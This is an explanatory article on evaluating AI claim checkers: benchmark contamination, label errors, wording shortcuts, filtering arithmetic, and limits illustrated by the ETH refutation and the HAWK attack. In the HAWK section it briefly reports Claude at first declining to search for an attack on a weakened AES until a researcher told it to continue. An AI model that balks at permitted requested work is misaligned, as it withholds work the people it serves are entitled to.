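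The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only three of the 188 model-benchmark pairs showed clear signs that the model had gained more than the others. The method can detect cheating. Models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions scored about 19 points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases, after a correction for the paraphrases' difficulty. One of them fell 17 places on a mathematics benchmark when Xiao and Cheng switched to paraphrases.

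This is reassuring for comparing very different models, but less so for comparing close competitors. The study's 47 models ranged from small to very large, which makes a high correlation easier to get, while six of the seven models in the latest SciConBench results are within 0.025 of one another. The study's models are also old by now, and its benchmarks cover school mathematics and general knowledge rather than scientific claims. None of its models could search the web, and in Matter-of-Fact, web search helped o4-mini far more than GPT-4o-mini.

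Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, found a more uneven effect on 100 questions from MMLU, one of the same benchmarks. When they referred to the key subjects of a question indirectly instead of by name, the average accuracy of six models fell 7 points. Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.3-70B lost almost 15 points each, while GPT-4o lost nothing. The models' ranking stayed the same, but Qwen's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 24 points to 9.

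Not all of that is evidence of memorisation, because an indirect question can be harder. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, which may have made them easier for it to answer. With only 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. Reddy and Karmakar also cite a cleaned-up version of MMLU that did change the ranking of models.

Editors and funders can't learn from a ranking, however stable, how many of a checker's verdicts will be right. If leaked answers add ten points to every model's accuracy, the ranking doesn't change, but a user who expects the best model to be wrong on one claim in ten will find it wrong on two in ten.

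## What does a benchmark score say about use in practice?

Even a test with no leaked answers can mislead users. How well its score predicts performance in practice also depends on where the reference answers came from and how closely the test resembles the user's own work.

### Where the reference answers come from

Developers rely on four main sources, each with its own bias:

| Source | Example | Likely bias |
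|---|---|---|
| Measured outcomes | Replications of published studies | Chance decides some outcomes, and researchers choose which claims to test |
| Expert ratings | SFBench | Experts may share a mistaken belief |
| False claims written by a model | Matter-of-Fact | The wording may differ from that of true claims |
| Errors inserted into sound papers | FLAWS | The errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones authors make |

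Measured outcomes are the most trustworthy, but they take so many resources to obtain that the tests are small. Language models can write claims easily, but people still have to check them. A language model wrote 872 false claims for *SCITAB* (2023), a benchmark about tables in computer science papers. The annotators who reviewed them had an agreement score of 0.63, where 1 is perfect, so even people who can see the table sometimes disagree about whether a claim is false.

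Developers also tend to keep only the hard cases. Xi and colleagues had two models insert errors into papers, then asked each model to find its own errors in a fresh session and discarded the ones it found. GPT-5 found 726 of the 1,358 errors that reached this stage. Its final score of 39.1% comes from errors that one of the two models had already missed, and it would probably have scored higher on the original set of errors.

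### How wrong reference answers limit a score

If 4% of the reference answers are wrong, a checker that makes no mistakes will disagree with all of those and score 96%. An imperfect checker loses a little less, because some of its mistakes will match a wrong reference answer. For yes-or-no questions, if the two kinds of mistake are unrelated and e is the share of wrong reference answers:

measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − e) + (1 − true accuracy) × e

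| True accuracy | Measured accuracy if 4% of reference answers are wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% | 96.0% |
| 98% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 86.8% |
| 72% | 70.2% |

Errors in the reference answers matter little for a checker that scores 72%, but a lot for one that scores 94%, which may be almost perfect. A score well above 96% would be suspicious, because the checker would have to be repeating those errors. This could happen if the models that wrote the reference answers were similar to the ones being tested.

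The figure of 4% is realistic. Jansen and colleagues put the quality of Matter-of-Fact at 96%, although most of the other 4% of claims broke the benchmark's rules, for example by mentioning the source paper, rather than having a wrong label.

Tan and colleagues, who had one of the two leading systems in the SciClaimEval competition, reviewed each of their system's remaining mistakes. They attribute most of them to wrong labels or to edits that nobody could detect from the image. If they are right, the score understates the system's ability, though they have an obvious interest in blaming the test.

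### Can the wording give away the label?

When true claims come from papers and false ones from a model, a checker can score well by detecting which ones the model wrote. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, looked for such shortcuts in 14 benchmarks. Their program has no access to the question and uses only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and how many negations and hedging words it contains.

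On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, the program classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. To compare benchmarks, the team used AUC, the chance that the program ranks a random true answer above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The program reached 0.82 on MedHallu, which pairs conclusions from medical papers with false answers written by a model, and 0.97 on HaluEval QA, where the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3.

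*MedFabric* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) removed this shortcut from the MedHallu material. A model rewrote the true answers in its own style, then changed a single fact in each to produce the false ones. Programs that used only surface features separated true from false answers 80–88% of the time on the original pairs, but only 31–56% of the time on the new ones.

A more general test is to withhold the evidence. If a checker still does better than chance with the claim alone, something other than the evidence is helping it. *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking* (2022) reports that models trained on SciFact's claims without the abstracts scored well above chance. Kumar, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not Routed*, ran a similar test on 162 claims about tables and charts, training simple classifiers on the internal activations of three open models.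 With the claim alone, the classifiers reached an AUC of 0.58 to 0.67, compared with 0.84 to 0.89 when the models also saw a chart. These AUCs may all be slightly too high, because the team used the test data to pick the best layer of each model.

A checker that beats chance without seeing the evidence hasn't necessarily used a shortcut, because it may be using knowledge of the subject. Predictions based on six surface features use no medical knowledge, so any accuracy above chance must come from the wording. If a large model does much better, the difference probably comes from medical knowledge, although it could also come from subtler cues in the wording.

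Whether a checker should use its prior knowledge depends on the task. A feasibility checker is supposed to use it, and Matter-of-Fact normally provides only the claim, so withholding evidence can't reveal a shortcut there. But a checker that decides whether a paper supports a claim should rely on the paper, even when its prior knowledge suggests the claim is true.

Removing one shortcut from a benchmark can create another, as happened when Ho and colleagues used paired evidence in SciClaimEval. Tan and colleagues found a further leak in the development data, which listed the supporting version of the evidence first. A model shown both versions in that order chose correctly 97% of the time, compared with 82% when the order was reversed.

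### When the checker gets the wrong evidence

Many benchmarks give the checker the passage it needs, while in practice a search has to find it. Kwok and colleagues tested a strong language model on MedFabric with both right and wrong passages. Its macro-F1 was 0.91 with the right passage and about 0.35 with a wrong one, which was worse than with no passage. A program that always gives the same answer would score 0.33.

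No system scored above about 0.60 without the right passage, and clinicians who saw passages from a search scored 0.53. These scores may be slightly low, because annotators confirmed only 86% of a sample of 120 false answers as factual errors.

Letting one checker abstain when the passage didn't resemble the question raised its macro-F1 from 0.61 to 0.74. The user then has to handle the difficult cases it skipped some other way, so a score for a system that can abstain means little without the share of cases it answered.

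### Filtering 1,000 hypotheses

Jansen and colleagues consider a system that generates hypotheses of which only 1% are true, and ask what happens if a model filters them before anyone runs an experiment. They use the results for o4-mini with a search of earlier papers, which accepted 60% of the true claims and 18% of the false ones. For 1,000 hypotheses, that gives:

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
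| Passed by the filter | 6 | 178 | 184 |
| Rejected | 4 | 812 | 816 |
| All hypotheses | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Using the model as a filter avoids 82% of the experiments but rejects four of the ten true hypotheses. Only 3.3% of the hypotheses it passes are true, compared with 77% of the claims it passes on the benchmark, where half of all claims are true.

A filter like this can still be a good bargain. Without it, a laboratory needs 100 experiments per discovery, and with it about 31. The choice depends on what a discovery is worth:

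- If it is worth less than about 31 experiments, even the filtered list isn't worth testing.
- If it is worth between 31 and 204 experiments, the laboratory should test only what the filter passes.
- If it is worth more than about 204 experiments, the laboratory should test all 1,000, because the four lost discoveries are worth more than the 816 experiments saved.

These figures assume that the supply of hypotheses is limited. If a system can generate as many as the laboratory wants, filtering looks much better. A laboratory that can run 1,000 experiments could filter about 5,400 hypotheses and expect 33 discoveries instead of 10. The filtering would cost about $150 at the $27 per 1,000 claims that Jansen and colleagues report.

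The calculation treats all discoveries as equally valuable, but the four that the filter loses may be the most surprising, which are often the most important. It also assumes that the false hypotheses are as easy to reject as the false claims in the benchmark. They may be harder, because a model wrote the benchmark claims to be false, whereas a hypothesis generator is meant to propose true ones. If the filter passed 36% of the false hypotheses instead of 18%, only 1.7% of what it passed would be true.

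### Right once, or right every time?

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether a model is right every time. Its 544 questions are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. To pass a group, a model must answer each variant correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers.

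The best five of the 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but passed only 86% of the groups on average. If each of the 16 tries in a group had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would pass 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the groups. The real figure is higher because the mistakes are concentrated in a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, which running a checker several times and taking a majority vote can't fix.

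A small gap between models on single tries can become a large one on whole groups. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole groups, though refusals to answer account for about four of those 29 points. An author who wants to find as many errors as possible before submitting a paper may only need a checker that finds each error once in several runs, but an editor who wants to treat every submission alike needs one that gives consistent results.

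The failure rates don't carry over to ordinary use, because the questions aren't about science and Kelly and colleagues chose ones that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also didn't test whether people are consistent. But misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning helped much less with images than with text. A checker that reads graphs may well have the same weakness.

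### Why explanations are harder to score

A right verdict can rest on bad reasoning, so users also need to know whether the explanation is sound. A program can check a verdict against a label, but this works less well for explanations, because a correct one may not resemble the reference answer. *MultiVerS* (2021) reports that two people who annotated 151 pairs of claims and abstracts from SciFact tended to agree on whether the abstract supported the claim but often disagreed on which sentences showed it. A test that required an answer to cite the same sentences as the reference would therefore penalise some good answers.

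*Beyond Verdicts* (2026) separately scores whether the verdict is right, whether the reasoning follows the expert's, and, if it doesn't, whether the reasoning is still relevant, grounded in the study and sufficient. The separation matters because every claim in the test misrepresents a study, so a program that always answered "incorrect" would get every verdict right.

For SFBench, Costello and colleagues had experts grade each explanation on five-point scales for correctness and completeness. An explanation of why a claim is feasible is complete only if it covers everything the grader considers crucial, and two experts may disagree about what is crucial.

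Language models could grade explanations much more cheaply, but Costello and colleagues cite studies in which models favoured answers from their own model family. A second judge from another company can reveal some of this bias. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 and then Gemini 4 Carbon classify the causes of 1,492 failures, and their classifications matched for 84% of them. Both judges can make the same mistake, so people still need to grade a sample.

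A model's final answer can also contradict its explanation. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model, usually a small one, made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer, so a grader who looked only at the reasoning would have passed it.

### When people write for the checker

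A checker's measured accuracy applies to claims that nobody wrote or chose with the checker in mind. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) makes the general point that how convincing a claim looks is evidence of its truth only while the two are correlated. Choosing claims because they look convincing weakens that correlation, even if nobody intends to deceive.

If authors run an error checker before they submit and fix everything it finds, their papers improve, but the remaining errors are mostly ones the checker misses. An editor who then runs the same checker will find few of them and still get false alarms. The filtering in FLAWS had the same effect. At the last stage, GPT-5 found more than half of its own errors, and Xi and colleagues kept only errors it had missed in that run.

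The effect is stronger when someone can try many proposals and submit whichever one passes. Suppose each of the 1,000 hypotheses comes in ten versions, and the filter judges each version independently. The chance that at least one version of a false hypothesis passes is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or 86%. Nearly all of the true hypotheses pass too, so only about 1.2% of what passes is true, barely more than the 1% before filtering. Real verdicts on similar versions would not be independent, so the filter would lose less of its value, but it would still lose some.

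Switching to another checker only partly helps, because models often fail on the same cases. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested got the same variant wrong at least once, while the other three variants caused few mistakes.

The best protection is to keep measuring the checker on the proposals it now receives. A laboratory already does part of this, since it tests everything that passes. If 184 experiments confirm two hypotheses instead of the expected six, the checker may have stopped working. Measuring how many true hypotheses the checker rejects takes much more work. If four of 816 rejected hypotheses are true, the laboratory would need an average of about 200 extra experiments to find one of them.

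## If a claim passes every check, is it true?

A checker that made no algebra mistakes, found every relevant paper, and always judged correctly whether the evidence supports a claim would still certify false claims, such as the early report of a niobium-86 state that doesn't exist. Real models are far less reliable than this, and often fail to recognise even widely discussed retracted papers.

### What a perfect reader would certify

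Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a formula for the share of statistically significant findings that are true:

share true = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

R is the number of true hypotheses that researchers in a field test for every false one. The power, 1 − β, is the chance that a study detects a relationship that exists. The threshold, α, is the chance that a study reports a relationship when none exists, and is usually 5%. If one hypothesis in five is true, R is 1/4. With a power of 50%, the share of significant findings that are true is 0.125 / (0.25 − 0.125 + 0.05), or 71%. The perfect reader would certify the other 29% too, because those papers also report a significant result.

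Ioannidis extends the formula to cover bias and competition between teams. This table applies each version to 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true:

| Situation | True hypotheses reported as findings | False hypotheses reported as findings | Share of findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest study of each | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| One study of each, with 10% bias | 110 | 116 | 49% |
| Five honest studies of each, at least one significant | 194 | 181 | 52% |

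A bias of 10% means that researchers report a finding in one in ten of the cases where a proper analysis would have found nothing, for example by leaving out patients whose results don't fit. This much bias is enough to make most findings false. If five honest teams test each hypothesis and only the successful ones publish, the share of false findings is almost as high, because each false hypothesis gets five chances to pass by luck.

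A false claim can pass a check even against many papers. Ioannidis imagines a literature that links 60 nutrients to a tumour when none of them affects it. The reported effects would measure only the bias in the field, but a checker that searched this literature would find support for all 60 claims.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that more claims are false than many people suspect, but call the argument partly circular. They object that the model doesn't let any study provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007), in *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answers that findings in the original paper's examples have anywhere from a 0.1% to an 85% chance of being true, and that the formula works with any threshold.

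If the threshold is 0.5% instead of 5% and the power stays at 50%, only four false hypotheses pass and 96% of findings are true. But a bias of 10% lowers that to 57%, so strong statistics are reassuring only if the researchers produced them honestly and carefully, which is hard to tell from a paper.

Wren (2005) makes an objection in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks* that matters more for checkers. The formula needs R, the share of hypotheses that were true before anyone tested them, and nobody knows R. A checker can find the p-value in a paper and sometimes work out the power, but it has to guess R. It might estimate R from past replications in the same field.

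### Does passing one check help with the next?

*Assessments of credibility in the social and behavioural sciences* (Abatayo and 85 co-authors, 2026) combined the evidence from the whole SCORE programme to test whether a paper that passes one check will probably pass the others. According to the Center for Open Science, it found that the measures of repeatability and credibility are only weakly related to one another, and that broadly applicable shortcuts are unlikely to exist.

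About 74% of the papers SCORE tested were at least approximately reproducible, and 49% of those it tried to replicate did replicate. If the correlation between reproducibility and replication were as weak as 0.1, 52% of the reproducible papers would replicate, compared with 41% of the others. Learning that a paper is reproducible would then raise its chance of replicating by only three percentage points, from 49% to 52%.

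Some of the weakness may come from noise in each measure. A replication can fail by chance, for example, and such errors make any real relationship look weaker than it is. But an editor has only these noisy measures to use.

The Center for Open Science also points out that a study's credibility depends on things that repeating it doesn't test, such as whether its methods are valid and how its authors managed competing interests. A badly worded questionnaire, for example, may produce the same misleading result every time.

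### True claims that a checker would have rejected

A checker can also reject a true claim, and a checker that relies on the literature is most likely to do this when the result is surprising. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a recent example. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a computer must set n variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition involves three variables, as in "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

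Faster methods exist, but in 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed that all of them need at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Computer scientists used this conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), to argue that many other problems are hard.

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly 2^(n log log n / √log n), ignoring constants. The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work. The result came with a Lean proof, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon after.

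A month earlier, a checker that relied on the literature would probably have classified such an algorithm as infeasible. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), on the same blog, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as the strong version of ETH, but that researchers were unlikely to disprove them soon. In *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Williams said he thought the strong version was false but acknowledged that this was a minority opinion. He turned out to be right, so a checker that followed majority opinion would have given the wrong answer.

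Much of the evidence for conjectures like this was that people had tried and failed to refute them. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why people believed two similar conjectures. The first reason was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and found none. Gasarch described this as worth noting but not mathematical evidence. A thousand papers that assume a conjecture for this reason provide little more evidence than one, because they all rest on the same failed attempts.

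The experts may still have been reasonable. *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* (Barak, 2012) argues that researchers shouldn't stay agnostic about an open problem when they have evidence short of a proof. A checker that gave ETH a 95% chance of being true could have been well calibrated, since one in twenty such forecasts should be wrong. But it would be a mistake to stop investigating ETH because of that forecast.

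The wording of the claim matters too. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the version of the new algorithm that achieves the speed above does so only on inputs with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any input that fits in a computer's memory, it tries every combination. "A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT exists" is true, but this algorithm therefore won't help an engineer solve real problems faster.

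The refutation also affects papers that contain no mistake. Many theorems have the form "if ETH is true, this problem takes exponential time". These theorems are still valid, and a proof assistant would still accept them, but they no longer give any reason to believe the problem is hard. Fortnow notes that their conclusions may still be true, so a checker shouldn't reject them either.

### HAWK and the attack that seemed infeasible

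HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message. Its designers submitted it to the US standards agency NIST, which was looking for schemes that would resist quantum computers. Experts reviewed it for two years, over two rounds, and found no serious weakness. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported an attack on HAWK that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had developed in about 60 hours with occasional human guidance.

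The attack cut the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as the designers intended. A perfect reader of the earlier papers would have certified the figure of 2⁶⁴, because the best published attack needed that many steps.

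The model nearly missed the attack for the same reason. Two of its agents looked at the key idea, and one rejected it as infeasible before the other found a way to make it work. In a second project, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, Claude at first wouldn't look for a better attack, responding that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence". After a researcher told it to keep looking for something new, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far too slow to use.

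When an OpenAI model refuted a well-known conjecture, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that belief in the conjecture had probably limited human progress on it. A feasibility checker could make this problem worse, because if funders reject every proposal it labels infeasible, nobody does the work that would show the label was wrong.

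### What does a test actually test?

Scientists face this difficulty too. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with many background assumptions, such as how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but logic alone doesn't show which. W. V. Quine extended the argument beyond physics in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), and held that people can keep any statement, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

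Suppose a new trial finds that extra water doesn't lower blood pressure. The claim may be false, but perhaps the participants didn't drink the water or the monitors were faulty. In practice, researchers can often say which explanation is more likely. If the claim had a 60% chance of being true before the trial and the background assumptions had a 90% chance, independently, there are four possibilities:

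| | Assumptions hold | Assumptions fail |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 54% | 6% |
| Claim is false | 36% | 4% |

Blood pressure should fall if the claim is true and the assumptions hold, so the negative result rules out that case, which had a 54% chance. If the result is equally likely in the other three cases, the claim now has a 6 / 46 = 13% chance of being true. If the assumptions had only a 60% chance of holding, the claim would still have a 38% chance. A failed test is therefore strong evidence against a claim only when people have good reason to trust the rest of the experiment.

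Duhem's argument also applies to automated checks. When a checker reports that a table contradicts a claim, the claim may be wrong, or the parser may have dropped a minus sign. A pass depends on background assumptions too. The estimate of HAWK's security depended on the assumption that nobody could find a certain hidden symmetry in its underlying mathematical structure. Earlier researchers had proved that finding one would allow an attack, but they had not settled whether anyone could find it.

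### How do people recognise a good experiment?

The sociologist Harry Collins described a related problem in *Changing Order* (1985). Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, and other groups built detectors that found nothing. Physicists couldn't tell whether a detector worked without knowing whether there were waves to detect, and they couldn't know that without a working detector. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. When scientists disagree about the right result, they can't use it to decide which experiments were good, and Collins argued that social factors help to end the dispute.

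The philosopher Allan Franklin replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that physicists could test the detectors independently, for example by feeding in artificial pulses and checking whether the detectors registered them. This is a good answer, but only to the extent that the artificial pulses resembled the real signal, which was also disputed.

Planted errors test error checkers in the same way, and have the same weakness if they don't resemble the mistakes authors make. Feasibility checkers are harder to test, because their reference answers are often expert opinions, which can't settle a disagreement between a checker and an expert.

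The regress doesn't arise when everyone can recognise success. The HAWK attack is a program that recovers keys, so anyone can run it and see whether it works. Anthropic's researchers tested an attack on a weakened version of the cipher LEA by choosing a random key and checking that the attack recovered it within hours. The AES attack is too slow to run, so people had to check the reasoning, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident in it.

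### Are human reviewers any better?

Defenders of automated checking can reply that human reviewers have no direct access to the truth either. They usually judge a paper by reading it, and Ioannidis's 29% of false findings would get past a perfect human reader just as easily. Human experts reviewed HAWK for two years. Ioannidis also writes that expert opinion is extremely unreliable, and that prestigious researchers may use peer review to suppress findings that refute their own. On this view, a checker only needs to do better than the available reviewers.

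For tasks that consist of reading, automated checkers should be compared with human reviewers. It would be unfair to reject an error checker for missing 30% of planted errors if the reviewers it assists miss more. But in SCORE, people were reasonably good at predicting whether findings would replicate, while none of the three automated systems was. Some reviewers also know things that are never published, such as that a certain test often gives false positives in their laboratory.

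A sound paper can also have less chance of being accepted somewhere when many journals use the same checker. Suppose a sound but surprising paper has a 20% chance of acceptance at each of three journals. If their reviewers judge independently, the chance that at least one journal accepts it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If all three journals follow the same checker and it always gives the same verdict, the chance is 20%.

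A shared checker would keep out more flawed papers than independent reviewers would, but it would also keep out more good ones by mistake. If each journal misses a certain error half the time, an author who tries three journals with independent reviewers has an 88% chance of getting the flawed paper published, compared with 50% if the journals share a checker. Human reviewers aren't fully independent, since they learn from the same textbooks, so the real differences would be smaller.

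### What a new observation adds

A reader can't distinguish between two situations that would have produced the same papers. In the example of the 60 nutrients, the literature might look the same whether the nutrients affect the tumour or the researchers were biased. Rereading it, even with a better model, wouldn't help, but a large, well-run trial would, because its result should depend on whether the nutrients have an effect.

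Careful reasoning can sometimes produce new results from what people already know. Refuting ETH required no new observations of nature, because the answer follows from mathematics, and Claude found the HAWK attack through reasoning and computation. But reasoning from existing papers can show whether a drug works or an alloy cracks only if those papers contain enough evidence.

*Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) shows how replication raises the share of findings that are true. In the first example, 100 true and 40 false hypotheses produced significant results. If researchers test all 140 again with the same power and threshold, about 50 of the true hypotheses and two of the false ones will pass, so 96% of the findings that pass twice are true.

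| | True after one significant study | True after two significant studies |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 71% | 96% |
| 10% bias in the first study only | 49% | 90% |
| 10% bias in both studies | 49% | 78% |

The second study is most useful when it doesn't share the first one's faults. This also reduces Duhem's problem, because a different laboratory with different instruments relies on different background assumptions, and the two sets are less likely to fail in the same direction.

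A failed replication can be weak evidence that a finding is false. If the second study had 50% power, 50 true hypotheses and 38 false ones would fail it, so 57% of the findings that failed would still be true. If the study were large enough to have 90% power, only ten true hypotheses would fail, and that share would drop to 21%.

Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of 600 reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Researchers had studied 166 of them at least three times, and only six of those replicated consistently. A checker that made no mistakes but saw only the first paper on each link could still have passed all 166.
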